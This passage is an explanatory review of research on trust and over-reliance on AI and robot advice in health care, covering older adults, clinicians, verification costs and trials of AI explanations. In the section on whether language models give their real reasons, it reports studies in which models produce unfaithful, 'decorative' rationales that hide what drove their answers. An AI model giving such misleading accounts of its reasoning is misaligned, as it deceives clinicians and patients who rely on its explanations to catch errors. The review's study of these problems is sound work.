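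More recent work with older people has also measured attitudes. In *Older Adults’ Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions* (Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025), 23 people aged 60 to 80 played a game with two robots. One robot answered accurately and corrected the other, which kept making mistakes. Participants trusted the accurate robot more and were more willing to use it, but many favoured a robot because they liked its looks or because it made humanlike mistakes, which some took as a sign of intelligence.

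After the game, participants were also more willing to use robots in sensitive settings such as health care. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, trust fell, and the samples are too small to tell which result would be replicated. If the increase is real, it is concerning, because skill at a game doesn't show that a robot knows the right dose of a medicine.

In *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions* (Falcon, Hu and Rogers, 2026), 12 people aged 62 to 81 used a household robot called Stretch and then watched it fail at a task. They disagreed about how much the failure affected their trust, but said the effect would depend on how often the robot failed and how serious the consequences were. They also thought that words such as "sincere" and "moral", which appear in standard trust questionnaires, didn't suit robots. They judged the robot by whether it worked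 reliably, so those questionnaires may not measure trust in robots well.

Participants in these two studies received no wrong health advice, so the results cannot show how many would have followed it. For chatbots, Yarza Navarro-Schär cites a 2025 experiment by Shekar and colleagues in which many respondents rated medical answers from AI as at least as trustworthy as answers from physicians. This finding is also about trust ratings, and it concerns people in general rather than older people or care staff.

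### What a body, a voice and a humanlike manner add

Some evidence suggests that humanlike features change older people's behaviour more than the trust they report. *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, 2012) compared how younger and older adults responded to a decision aid with a few humanlike features. The features affected trust mainly among younger adults, but affected how much both groups depended on the aid. A trust questionnaire would have missed much of the effect on older adults, which is a good reason not to treat the Plymouth trust scores as a guide to behaviour.

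The aid in that experiment was reasonably reliable, so depending on it more was often sensible. Pak suggests giving a good aid humanlike features when people use it too little. The same features could presumably make people follow a bad aid too.

Hertz and Wiese also found that people took more advice as the adviser became more humanlike, from a computer to a robot to a person. When participants knew what the task was before they chose an adviser, they tended to choose a person for a social task and a machine for an analytical one, picking the robot more often than the computer. Someone who sees drug dosing as a matter of calculation might therefore accept a robot's advice about doses more readily than its advice about grief.

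The choice of voice seems to matter less. In research on voice assistants that give health guidance, participants trusted a younger male voice more than an older male voice or a younger female one, but the effect on trust and on their intention to rely on the assistant was small. Participants' sense of how similar the assistant was to them predicted trust better than the voice did. These comparisons were only between voices, so they do not show whether people are more likely to follow advice they hear than advice they read.

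A humanlike body can also put people off. In the Plymouth pilot, the robot offered seven people a handshake, but only three took its hand, and one of them complained about its hard, cold fingers. One woman who met the cold version said it intimidated her. But a 77-year-old man said you have to trust the robot because "it's just like (a) human being".

Hospital staff may face the same pressures. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care*, Gombolay, Yang and colleagues started from evidence that people trust suggestions from a machine with a body too much. In an experiment, they gave nurses and doctors on a labour and delivery floor good and poor recommendations from a robot and from a computer, and measured how much the staff trusted and depended on each. The software that made the recommendations had learned from demonstrations by experts.

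*Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) reports how often labour-ward nurses accepted advice from software of this type, which recommends how to allocate the ward's resources. The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good suggestions (88.4%) in one trial and rejected 112 of 127 poor ones (88.2%) in another. They followed about 12% of the wrong advice, a far smaller share than clinicians followed in the experiments with medical images. The figures do not compare a robot with a computer, so they cannot show whether a robot's physical body affects how often nurses accept its advice.

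The nurses' task was probably easier, too. Some of the poor suggestions were impossible to carry out, which would have made them easy to reject. The poor suggestions also came together in one trial, so a nurse who noticed a few had reason to doubt the rest. And the test was meant to find out whether the software had learned to tell good decisions from bad ones. The researchers treated the nurses' verdicts as evidence that it had, so those verdicts are weak evidence of how well nurses catch a machine's errors.

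People seem to have been much less discerning in an emergency evacuation experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2017), which Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach describe in *The Development of Overtrust* (2021). Participants first saw a demonstration of a robot that was supposed to lead them to the nearest exit, and in half of the cases it failed. The researchers then released smoke and set off a fire alarm. Participants followed the robot even if it had failed in the demonstration, and even when they noticed it was going the wrong way.

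In earlier tests in a virtual environment, where nobody was in physical danger, people had not followed a faulty robot. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that danger may make people more eager to share responsibility with someone or something else. This could apply to a frightened patient, but a patient deciding about a pill usually has time to phone someone first, while a person responding to a fire alarm has little time to think. To find out whether the robot's body made a difference, researchers would also have to compare it with something like an illuminated arrow pointing the same wrong way.

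### How a good record reduces checking

A robot that works in someone's home has months to build a reputation. Ullrich and colleagues studied how a run of good performance affects people's willingness to check on a robot, using an imaginary one that feeds a cat. The 110 participants followed the story on video and had to imagine that they were on a four-week safari and had left the cat at home with the robot.

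Each day participants chose between two trips. One was an enjoyable day safari, during which they could not phone home. The other was a dull drive to another village, where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and call for emergency help if it had not. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. The cat died if a participant chose the safari on all three of those days.

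Trust rose quickly over the good days, and participants checked less often. The researchers also varied whether participants saw a demonstration of the robot's skills and whether they read about other people's experiences with it. Participants largely ignored this information or were influenced by it only for a time, and their own experience with the robot influenced them more.

It is reasonable to check a machine less often the longer it works without error, particularly when checking means giving up a day's pleasure. But three weeks is not much evidence of reliability. A robot that failed at random on one day in ten would have about an 11% chance of getting through 21 days without a fault. A robot's record is even less informative when circumstances change, for instance when a doctor alters a prescription and nobody updates the robot.

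This experiment supports the idea that early success leads people to accept later errors, for which there was little direct evidence among clinicians. However, the cat was fictional, participants faced no real loss, and the robot gave no advice, so they decided only whether to check its work. Someone who uses a medication robot every day has more at stake, but she may also have to decide whether to check it hundreds of times, and checking may seem a little more pointless each time.

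### Do older people trust machines more than younger people do?

Several experiments suggest that they do. In two experiments described by Ho and colleagues, drivers received traffic information from a computer, and older drivers trusted it more than younger ones did. In a flight simulation by Vincenzi and Mouloua, older participants were less likely than younger ones to notice when an automated system had failed.

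Other experiments found no difference between age groups. Participants in the flight simulation had three tasks to do at once. Hardy and colleagues used a similar simulation with two tasks, and younger and older people missed the automation's failures about equally often. Ho and colleagues conclude that age differences in reliance appear only when the workload is high. Checking a machine is an extra task, so a person who is already struggling may do as the machine says to save effort. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing a few separate studies, none of which varied the workload and measured its effect on both age groups.

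Some researchers cite a 2005 article by Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa, on trust in and reliance on a medication management system, as evidence that younger and older adults use automation similarly. That is hard to reconcile with Ho's description of older users who missed more doses and took more wrong ones. Both accounts could be right if older people followed the system more often overall but responded to changes in its reliability much as younger people did.

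The evidence is mixed even on that narrower point. Sanchez and colleagues asked people to count objects in a driving video while a decision aid updated them on a set of gauges. When the aid's reliability dropped from 80% to 60%, older people's trust ratings changed more than younger people's. Sanford and Maule had participants look for faults on three machines, one of which produced 60% of the faults. Younger people learned to check that machine first, but older people did not. Older people may notice that a machine is unreliable but find it harder to change what they do, although the two tasks were so different that this is only a guess.

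These experiments date from about 2005 or earlier, when people who are now 75 were in their early fifties. Ho and colleagues list unfamiliarity with computers as one possible reason for over-reliance, but it is probably a weaker reason now. All 23 participants in the 2025 study with two robots said they were adept with phones and computers. Working memory still declines with age, so if that decline is the main cause, experience with technology will not remove the age difference. Yarza Navarro-Schär considers it an open question how overtrust and undertrust in AI vary with age.

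Some older people also reject a machine that is working properly. In 2003, Honeywell installed a monitoring and reminder system in the homes of eleven older people for several months. It was meant to remind them about a medicine only if they had not taken it within a set period around the usual time. One woman took hers half an hour early, which was one minute outside that period, and received a reminder. The system had worked as intended, but users saw such reminders as mistakes, and at least one told the researchers that she did not trust it.

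## How could an explanation help someone catch an error?

An explanation can give a person something specific to check. If Honeywell's system had told the woman that she took her tablet one minute too early for it to count, she could have seen at once that the system was working and that she had not missed a dose. A stated reason might expose wrong advice just as quickly.

The AI's explanation might contain a false statement about the patient, such as an allergy she doesn't have. It might point to something irrelevant. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. Or it might leave out something important. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinician who distrusts a prediction because the AI has treated worrying laboratory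 results as harmless.

Explanations also matter after the decision. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) lists autonomy and accountability among the benefits that people commonly expect from them. A clinician who follows an unexplained recommendation can tell the patient only that the software advised it. A patient who is refused a treatment cannot object that the software had her age wrong if nobody knows that it used her age. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that accuracy is not enough when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources, because fair procedure also requires explanations.

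### A missing kidney result

Suppose a system recommends the standard dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots, for a 79-year-old woman with an irregular heart rhythm. The kidneys remove most of this drug from the body, and a test last week showed that hers work at about a quarter of the normal rate. At the standard dose, the drug would build up in her blood and could cause serious bleeding.

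Without an explanation, the patient's doctor sees a common drug at its usual dose. To catch the error, the doctor has to think of the patient's kidneys unprompted or work out the prescription from scratch.

Now suppose the system adds its reasons: irregular heart rhythm, age 79, weight 68 kg, no previous bleeding. The doctor notices that kidney function is missing from the list. She checks the latest blood results and finds the low figure in less than a minute. She then reduces the dose or chooses another drug.

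The doctor will notice that the kidney result is missing from the list only if she knows that the kidneys matter for this drug. A patient could read the same list at home and learn nothing from it. The list also has to reflect what the system used. If it shows only the four most influential facts out of 50, the system may have taken the kidney result into account, so its absence from the list means little. A language model might even write that the patient's kidney function is adequate without having used the result. If that is wrong, the doctor could easily find out by checking the result, but reading the sentence might stop her from checking.

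Explanations don't help with errors of omission, where the system gives no warning and therefore no reasons. Karraz and Shahin (2026) point out in *MDEF-AI* that these errors are recorded as the clinician's alone.

The argument for explanations therefore depends on four conditions:

- The explanation is faithful, or at least makes claims that the reader can check.
- Checking it takes less effort than doing the task again.
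- The reader understands it. *To explain or not to explain?* warns, for instance, that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.
- Explanations of wrong advice differ from explanations of right advice in a way that the reader can notice.

### How much can a reader learn from an explanation?

The last condition has a mathematical form, called a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(this explanation given right advice) / P(this explanation given wrong advice)

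P stands for probability. To update her view, the doctor multiplies the odds that the advice is right by this ratio. If the system is right in 80% of cases, the odds are 4 to 1 before she reads the explanation. The table uses invented figures to show the odds afterwards.

| What the doctor notices | How often with right advice | How often with wrong advice | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the advice is right |
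|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reasons omit the kidneys | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 40% |
| The reasons mention the kidneys | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 90% |
| The reasons are fluent and sound sensible | 95% | 95% | 1 | 80% |

If the explanation doesn't mention the kidneys, the chance that the advice is right falls from 80% to 40%. That is a good reason to check the blood results, though it doesn't prove the advice is wrong. Fluent wording has a ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether the advice is right or wrong, so it shouldn't make a doctor more confident in the advice.

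The ratio depends on the reader as well as the system. If a reader doesn't know that the kidneys matter, the list of medical facts will look sensible to her whether or not it mentions them, so for her the ratio is close to 1.

Fok and Weld describe two common situations in which an explanation is weaker evidence of whether an AI's advice is right. The AI may give a credible reason for a wrong recommendation, or a bad reason for a right one. In the second case, a doctor who notices the bad reason may reject good advice. Even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem herself, so the explanation saves her no time.

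### The cost of checking

In the anticoagulant example, the blood results gave the doctor much stronger evidence than the gap in the list did. The list helped mainly by showing her where to look. Fok and Weld argue that, in general, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer.

Highlighted text is enough to check an AI's answer to some questions but not others. A highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopaedia can confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise is not enough to confirm that a film review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Many medical judgements are more like judging the review. A highlighted laboratory value can show whether a patient's potassium is high, but a highlighted temperature and heart rate cannot show whether she has sepsis.

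On this view, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether it helps someone check the answer. Fok and Weld note that people often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. The justification doesn't report how they found the answer, but someone else can still use it to check the answer. A complete list of the numerical weights in a large model would be faithful, but a doctor with a patient waiting couldn't use it to check the model's advice.

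To support their theory, they sorted published experiments covering 29 tasks by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. It did in five tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, explanations gave no clear benefit of this kind. However, they already knew the results when they sorted the experiments, and none of the five tasks involved a clinical decision.

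Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain why ease of checking matters so much. They see over-reliance as a choice that depends on costs and benefits, and not as an inevitable weakness of the human mind. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of checking

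Suppose a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, and a full check takes three minutes and always works. A clinician who checks every case spends an average of 150 minutes per error caught. If an explanation shortens each check to 20 seconds, the average falls to about 17 minutes.

An explanation that takes as long to check as the task takes to do does not change this calculation. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, people judged the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient, which were about as hard to judge. A heat map may have the same problem, since the radiologist still has to interpret the scan.

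Five experiments tested this account with a total of 731 people, who looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Highlighting the AI's route made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve, but not in smaller ones. Written directions, which people had to trace step by step, worked no better than the answer alone. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents, rather than one cent, for each maze they solved.

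The mazes fully met the condition about likelihood ratios, because wrong routes always ran through a wall and right ones never did. The ratio for a route through a wall was therefore 0. The reasons given for medical advice rarely include evidence this conclusive.

Medical explanations can be designed to help physicians check an AI's diagnosis. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed 69 physicians a chest X-ray, the AI's diagnosis and four confirmed examples of the disease it had named. The examples are equally good whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so the physician has to spot any mismatch with the patient's X-ray herself. When the AI was wrong, physicians averaged 27% accuracy both with the examples and with the diagnosis alone. But these cases were hard, and physicians averaged only 24% on them without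 AI.

### Should developers explain AI or validate it?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam object that current methods of explanation cannot justify a decision about a single patient. They want developers to rely instead on validation, which means testing how well a system performs on patients whose data wasn't used to build it. Cinà and colleagues summarise the objection as saying that explanations may help people study how a model behaves in general, but someone looking at a single case often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and has to rely on intuition.

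If a heat map highlights an organ, the viewer may assume that the program recognised the organ, even if it responded to something else in the same place. Hildt describes a study in which Shad and colleagues trained three programs to classify brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. All three were more than 82% accurate. The researchers then used LIME, which builds a simpler model to approximate how a program reached a particular output. LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each program. The programs may have relied on different regions, or LIME may have approximated them badly, and a doctor looking at one of the maps could not tell which.

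Tools that used heat maps were also consistently worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. That study is several years old, but *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still describes explanation methods as unstable and often unfaithful to the model.

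A poor explanation could also be worse than none. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, use the term "ersatz understanding" for when people wrongly think they understand a model because a second program has produced reasons for its output. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports Ghassemi's concern that people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate.

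The philosopher Alex London argues more broadly for putting accuracy ahead of explanation. Doctors already use many treatments that trials have shown to be effective without knowing how they work, and choosing a less accurate model because it can be explained could harm patients. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

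One reply is that drugs are a poor comparison. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she knows why she is prescribing it to this patient, and she can withhold it if the patient is very different from those in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen respond that she can do the same with an unexplained model if its developers publish details of the patients whose data they used. This works for differences such as age or ethnicity, but not for the anticoagulant case, because the data could include many 79-year-olds with kidney disease and the system could still overlook this patient's latest test.

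Another reply is that results from validation may not hold elsewhere. Blackman and Veerapen cite a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. They answer that this is a fault in the program and its training data, which developers can address without explaining each output. That is fair, and explaining each diagnosis would not have made the poorly lit images gradable.

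The best reply is probably from Cinà and colleagues. They accept that heat maps are hard to interpret, because a single pixel means nothing, but point out that many systems use health records instead of images. If an explanation lists the patient's weight and blood sugar as the basis for a prediction, a clinician knows what those are and can judge whether they should matter. They also argue that a hospital can insist on both explanation and validation rather than choose between them.

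Accuracy alone also doesn't guarantee that people will use good advice. Hildt describes software in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. In tests on recorded calls, it detected cases faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them. The software did not explain its alerts, and Hildt thinks this may have made dispatchers reluctant to rely on it. But nobody has tested that, and the number of false alarms could also have put them off.

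Validation measures how often a system is wrong, but a doctor can't use it to tell whether the advice for a particular patient is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that she can tell from current explanations either. Researchers can test this by collecting explanations for cases with known answers and counting how often each feature of the explanations appears with right advice and with wrong advice. Anyone buying a system for its explanations should ask for those figures along with its accuracy.

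### Do language models give their real reasons?

Researchers test whether a language model's rationale is faithful by changing something and seeing what happens to the answer. For the anticoagulant, they could replace the low kidney result with a normal one and run the model again. If the recommended dose changes but the rationale never mentions the kidneys, the rationale has left out a factor that affected the answer. If the dose stays the same whatever the kidney result, any discussion of the kidneys in the rationale probably had no effect on the answer.

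Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions too, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for A.

More recent work finds similar problems in medicine. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) audited medical chain-of-thought explanations by making changes of this kind and found, as its title suggests, that correct diagnoses can come with decorative reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that the reasons given for correct answers were often less faithful than those given for incorrect ones, possibly because a model recalls the answer to a familiar question and adds the reasoning afterwards. The paper compares this to a student who has memorised that older patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium.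 The student may do well in an exam but could miss the patient whose confusion comes from a stroke.

This result depends partly on measures of faithfulness that the paper introduces, and other measures might give different results. If it holds, a clinician cannot treat a right answer as a sign that the reasoning behind it was sound. The paper also warns against relying on consistency or consensus, so asking the model again, or asking a second model, would not settle whether the reasoning was sound.

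An explanation can help a doctor catch an error even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its advice. For example, she can check a claim that the patient's kidney function is normal against the blood results. But she can't conclude much from what the explanation leaves out, because the model may have used facts that aren't in it.

Patients who want to contest a decision have a greater need for faithful explanations, which give the system's actual reasons. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. If an explanation is unfaithful, a patient could disprove every stated reason for refusing her a treatment, and the system might still recommend refusing it, because its recommendation never depended on those reasons.

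## When do explanations make people accept wrong advice more often?

Written explanations can lead people to accept more wrong advice when the explanations are as convincing for wrong answers as for right ones. This happened in an experiment with medical students, and in some cases in a second experiment, in which doctors and students read chest X-rays. Heat maps, by contrast, did not clearly do harm in a large American trial, though they did not protect clinicians from a biased system either.

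If an explanation increases errors, rather than merely failing to help, that is a reason to remove it. To tell which is happening, researchers have to compare how often people accept wrong advice with and without an explanation.

### Written reasons in a prescribing test

In the preprint *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 cases from a bank of 817 exam questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Every case described a patient and listed five drugs, one of which was right. GPT-4o provided the advice and was right 73.4% of the time. The students had averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions beforehand, so they had good reason to consider its advice.

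The study used a human-first order, in which students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw the advice, and then divided the points again. The payment rules rewarded honest estimates, and better answers also earned a larger donation to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease.

About half of the students, chosen at random, saw an explanation with the advice. In one case, a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack needed a drug to lower the fats in his blood. The explanation covered his blood results, his classification in a very high-risk group and the reasons for choosing a statin over the alternative.

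Accuracy in this experiment means the share of points that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| AI's advice | Student's first answer | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All students | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | All students | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Wrong | Right | 35.7% | 21.3% |
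| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.7) and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong (1.8 to 8.0). In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between individual students, the loss was 4.4 points (0.3 to 8.6), so the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of benefit.

Explanations lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but raised it overall by about 3.3 points because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong.

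Explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students who had been right at first. After wrong advice without an explanation, these students gave the right drug only 35.7% of their points, so the recommendation alone had already drawn many of them away from it. With an explanation, the figure fell by another 14.4 percentage points. Students who had been wrong at first gained almost as much from explanations of right advice. In both cases, the explanation moved students towards the AI's answer.

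Explanations also made students more certain of their mistakes. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by squaring the share of points a student put on each drug and adding up the squares. The result is 0.2 if the points are spread evenly and 1 if they are all on one drug. After wrong advice, average certainty was 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one. A doctor who is more certain may be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague, although students in the experiment could do neither.

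### How a persuasive text inflates belief

Khanna and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of how the reader's beliefs change. They assume that a language model's explanations are equally persuasive for right and wrong answers, because it generates them from the details of the case, with no information about whether its answer is right. Persuasiveness therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, but the reader treats a persuasive explanation as a sign that the answer is right.

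For a choice between two options, the model comes to

belief afterwards = *pμψ* / (*pμψ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*))

where *p* is the reader's belief in the tool's answer before she sees the advice, *μ* is the tool's accuracy, and *ψ* is the extra weight she gives the answer because the explanation is persuasive. The researchers set *ψ* = exp(*λq*), where *q* is how good the explanation seems to her, from 0 to 1, and *λ* is how easily such explanations sway her. If they don't sway her at all, *ψ* is 1 and the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence.

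Suppose a doctor is choosing between two drugs and thinks the one the tool recommends has a 30% chance of being the right choice. If she treats the tool as 73% accurate, she multiplies 0.30 by 0.73 to get 0.219 for that drug, and 0.70 by 0.27 to get 0.189 for the other. These add up to 0.408, so she should now give the tool's drug a 0.219 / 0.408 chance of being right, or about 54%.

Now suppose a persuasive explanation leads her to treat the tool as 79.2% accurate, a rate Khanna and colleagues inferred from how far students moved when wrong advice came with an explanation. The same calculation gives about 62%, and *ψ* in the model is about 1.4. She has learned nothing new about the patient, so the extra eight points come only from giving the tool more credit than its record supports.

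The explanation accounts for only part of those eight points, because students who saw wrong advice without an explanation already behaved as if the AI were 75.8% accurate. The table applies all three rates to the doctor's choice and to that of a colleague who starts out more doubtful.

| Belief in the tool's answer beforehand | Tool treated as 73% accurate (its true rate) | As 75.8% accurate (no explanation) | As 79.2% accurate (explanation) |
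|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 57% | 62% |
| 22% | 43% | 47% | 52% |

The first doctor ends up favouring the tool's drug in every column, so the explanation changes her confidence but not her prescription. Her colleague starts out nearly undecided between the two drugs, so the explanation changes his prescription. An average shift of a few points can therefore reverse a few decisions and leave most unchanged.

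With five options, as in the experiment, a reader should move much further, because the tool's errors are spread over four other drugs and it is less likely to pick any particular wrong one. Someone who starts at 30% and treats the tool as 73% accurate should end at about 82%. A reader can therefore move a long way towards the AI's answer without over-relying on it. The preprint gives the example of a student who moves from 30% to 85%. It describes her as treating the AI as about 85% accurate, but its own formula puts that figure at 77%.

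Using 73% as the standard is also a problem. Students knew from the instructions only that the AI was more than 70% accurate, so assuming 79% was consistent with what they had been told. They learned the right answer after each case and could have kept count, but 15 cases are far too few to distinguish a tool that is right 73% of the time from one that is right 79% of the time.

The comparison between students with and without explanations avoids this problem, because both groups had the same instructions. Explanations raised the implied accuracy by 4.3 points for right advice and 3.3 points for wrong advice, which fits the idea that they were about equally persuasive in both cases. But the researchers assumed this and did not measure it. They could have done so, for instance, by asking other doctors to rate the explanations without knowing which answers were right.

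They also argue that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations increased the change in students' estimates more after wrong advice than after right advice. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because students who already favour the right drug can move their estimates only a little further towards it when the AI recommends it, but can change them a lot after wrong advice.

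### Advice given as probabilities

Readers might be more cautious if an AI tool shows how uncertain its advice is. To test this, Khanna and colleagues showed some students a single recommended drug and others the AI's top two choices with a percentage for each, such as 70% and 30%.

When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, seeing percentages seemed to help. Students who saw them gave the right drug 18.2% of their points, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation. Explanations lowered these figures to 11.6% and 7.3%. Only the first drop, of 6.6 percentage points, was statistically significant.

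The results show that the percentages failed to prevent the harm. Khanna and colleagues go further and conclude that percentages amplify it. They suggest that a good explanation of why one drug is 70% likely removes the doubt that the number was meant to raise. That could be true, but the gap between the two losses is 3.5 points with a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Students who saw both percentages and explanations did no worse on the AI's errors than students who saw only a recommendation.

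One reason may be that seeing the AI's second choice helps, because it may be right when the first is wrong. Only the students who saw percentages knew the second choice, although the researchers treat the two formats as carrying the same information.

### Competent students who were unsure

Khanna and colleagues also divided the students by how accurate and how certain they were before seeing any advice. Explanations did the most harm to students who were more accurate than most but less certain. Explanations cut these students' accuracy from 22.4% to 10.0% when the AI was wrong and raised it by only 3.6 points when the AI was right, a net loss of about 0.7 points. Students who were less accurate but more certain had a net gain of 9.9 points.

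It makes sense that competent but hesitant students would be vulnerable, since they tend to know the right answer but aren't confident enough to stick to it. The less accurate but more certain students had less room to get worse, because even without an explanation they gave the right drug only 8.6% of their points after wrong advice.

The first group, which the preprint calls "humble experts", were students who had done better than their classmates on these cases. The researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. They tested whether explanations of wrong advice harmed competent students more than others and found no statistically significant difference.

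They nevertheless use these groups to argue that AI systems should give explanations only to less competent users. They value this policy at $2.59 billion a year, compared with $1.82 billion for giving everyone explanations. Both figures assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. They also assume that practising doctors would respond as the students did, and that a one-point change in belief on an exam question equals a one-point change in accuracy with patients.

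The arithmetic also has problems. A gain of 3.3 percentage points on 500 million diagnoses at $11,000 each comes to about $181 billion, a hundred times the stated figure. More seriously, the selective policy's gain of 4.7 points seems to apply only to the half of users who would receive explanations. If the other half gain nothing, the average gain is about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from explaining to everyone.

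The researchers also propose showing explanations only when the AI is confident. But this filter would have removed very few errors, because the advice that passed their confidence threshold was right 74.4% of the time, barely more than the 73.4% for all advice.

### Heat maps that did not protect clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to see an AI's predictions with or without heat maps as explanations.

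The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer do their job, along with chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways) were as causes. The first two cases had no AI predictions, and clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements on them. The next six had AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, a ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

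University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so a clinician who understood them could have seen that the prediction had little to do with the patient's lungs.

The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

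| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. So the trial does not show that heat maps made the problem worse, and they may have helped modestly. But if heat maps had reliably exposed the bias, they should have cancelled most of the 11.3-point loss in accuracy, and even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

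Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating before they can use it to spot an error. Clinicians may also discount odd highlighting because heat maps for good predictions are often imprecise too. The trial did not test either of these possible reasons.

Heat maps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review. The surgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and these averages do not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

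### True statements in support of a wrong answer

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared written explanations with heat maps. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays: 20 with the AI's suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

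The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and participants decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. They believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same image classifier made all the suggestions. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. Three experienced radiologists had judged whether each suggestion was right and rated how much of each explanation was factually correct.

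On average across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. When the AI was wrong, participants given only text explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those given heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both.

These results show that text explanations did worse than the alternatives. The evidence that they also did worse than no explanation comes from a smaller set of cases, in which the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was mostly factually correct. In those cases, participants given text explanations agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points more often than participants given no explanation.

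An explanation can be factually correct and still support a wrong answer. For example, the text might accurately describe a shadow at the base of the left lung but attribute it to pneumonia when part of the lung has collapsed. A reader can easily find the shadow on the X-ray and may take it as confirmation of pneumonia, even though it fits both diagnoses.

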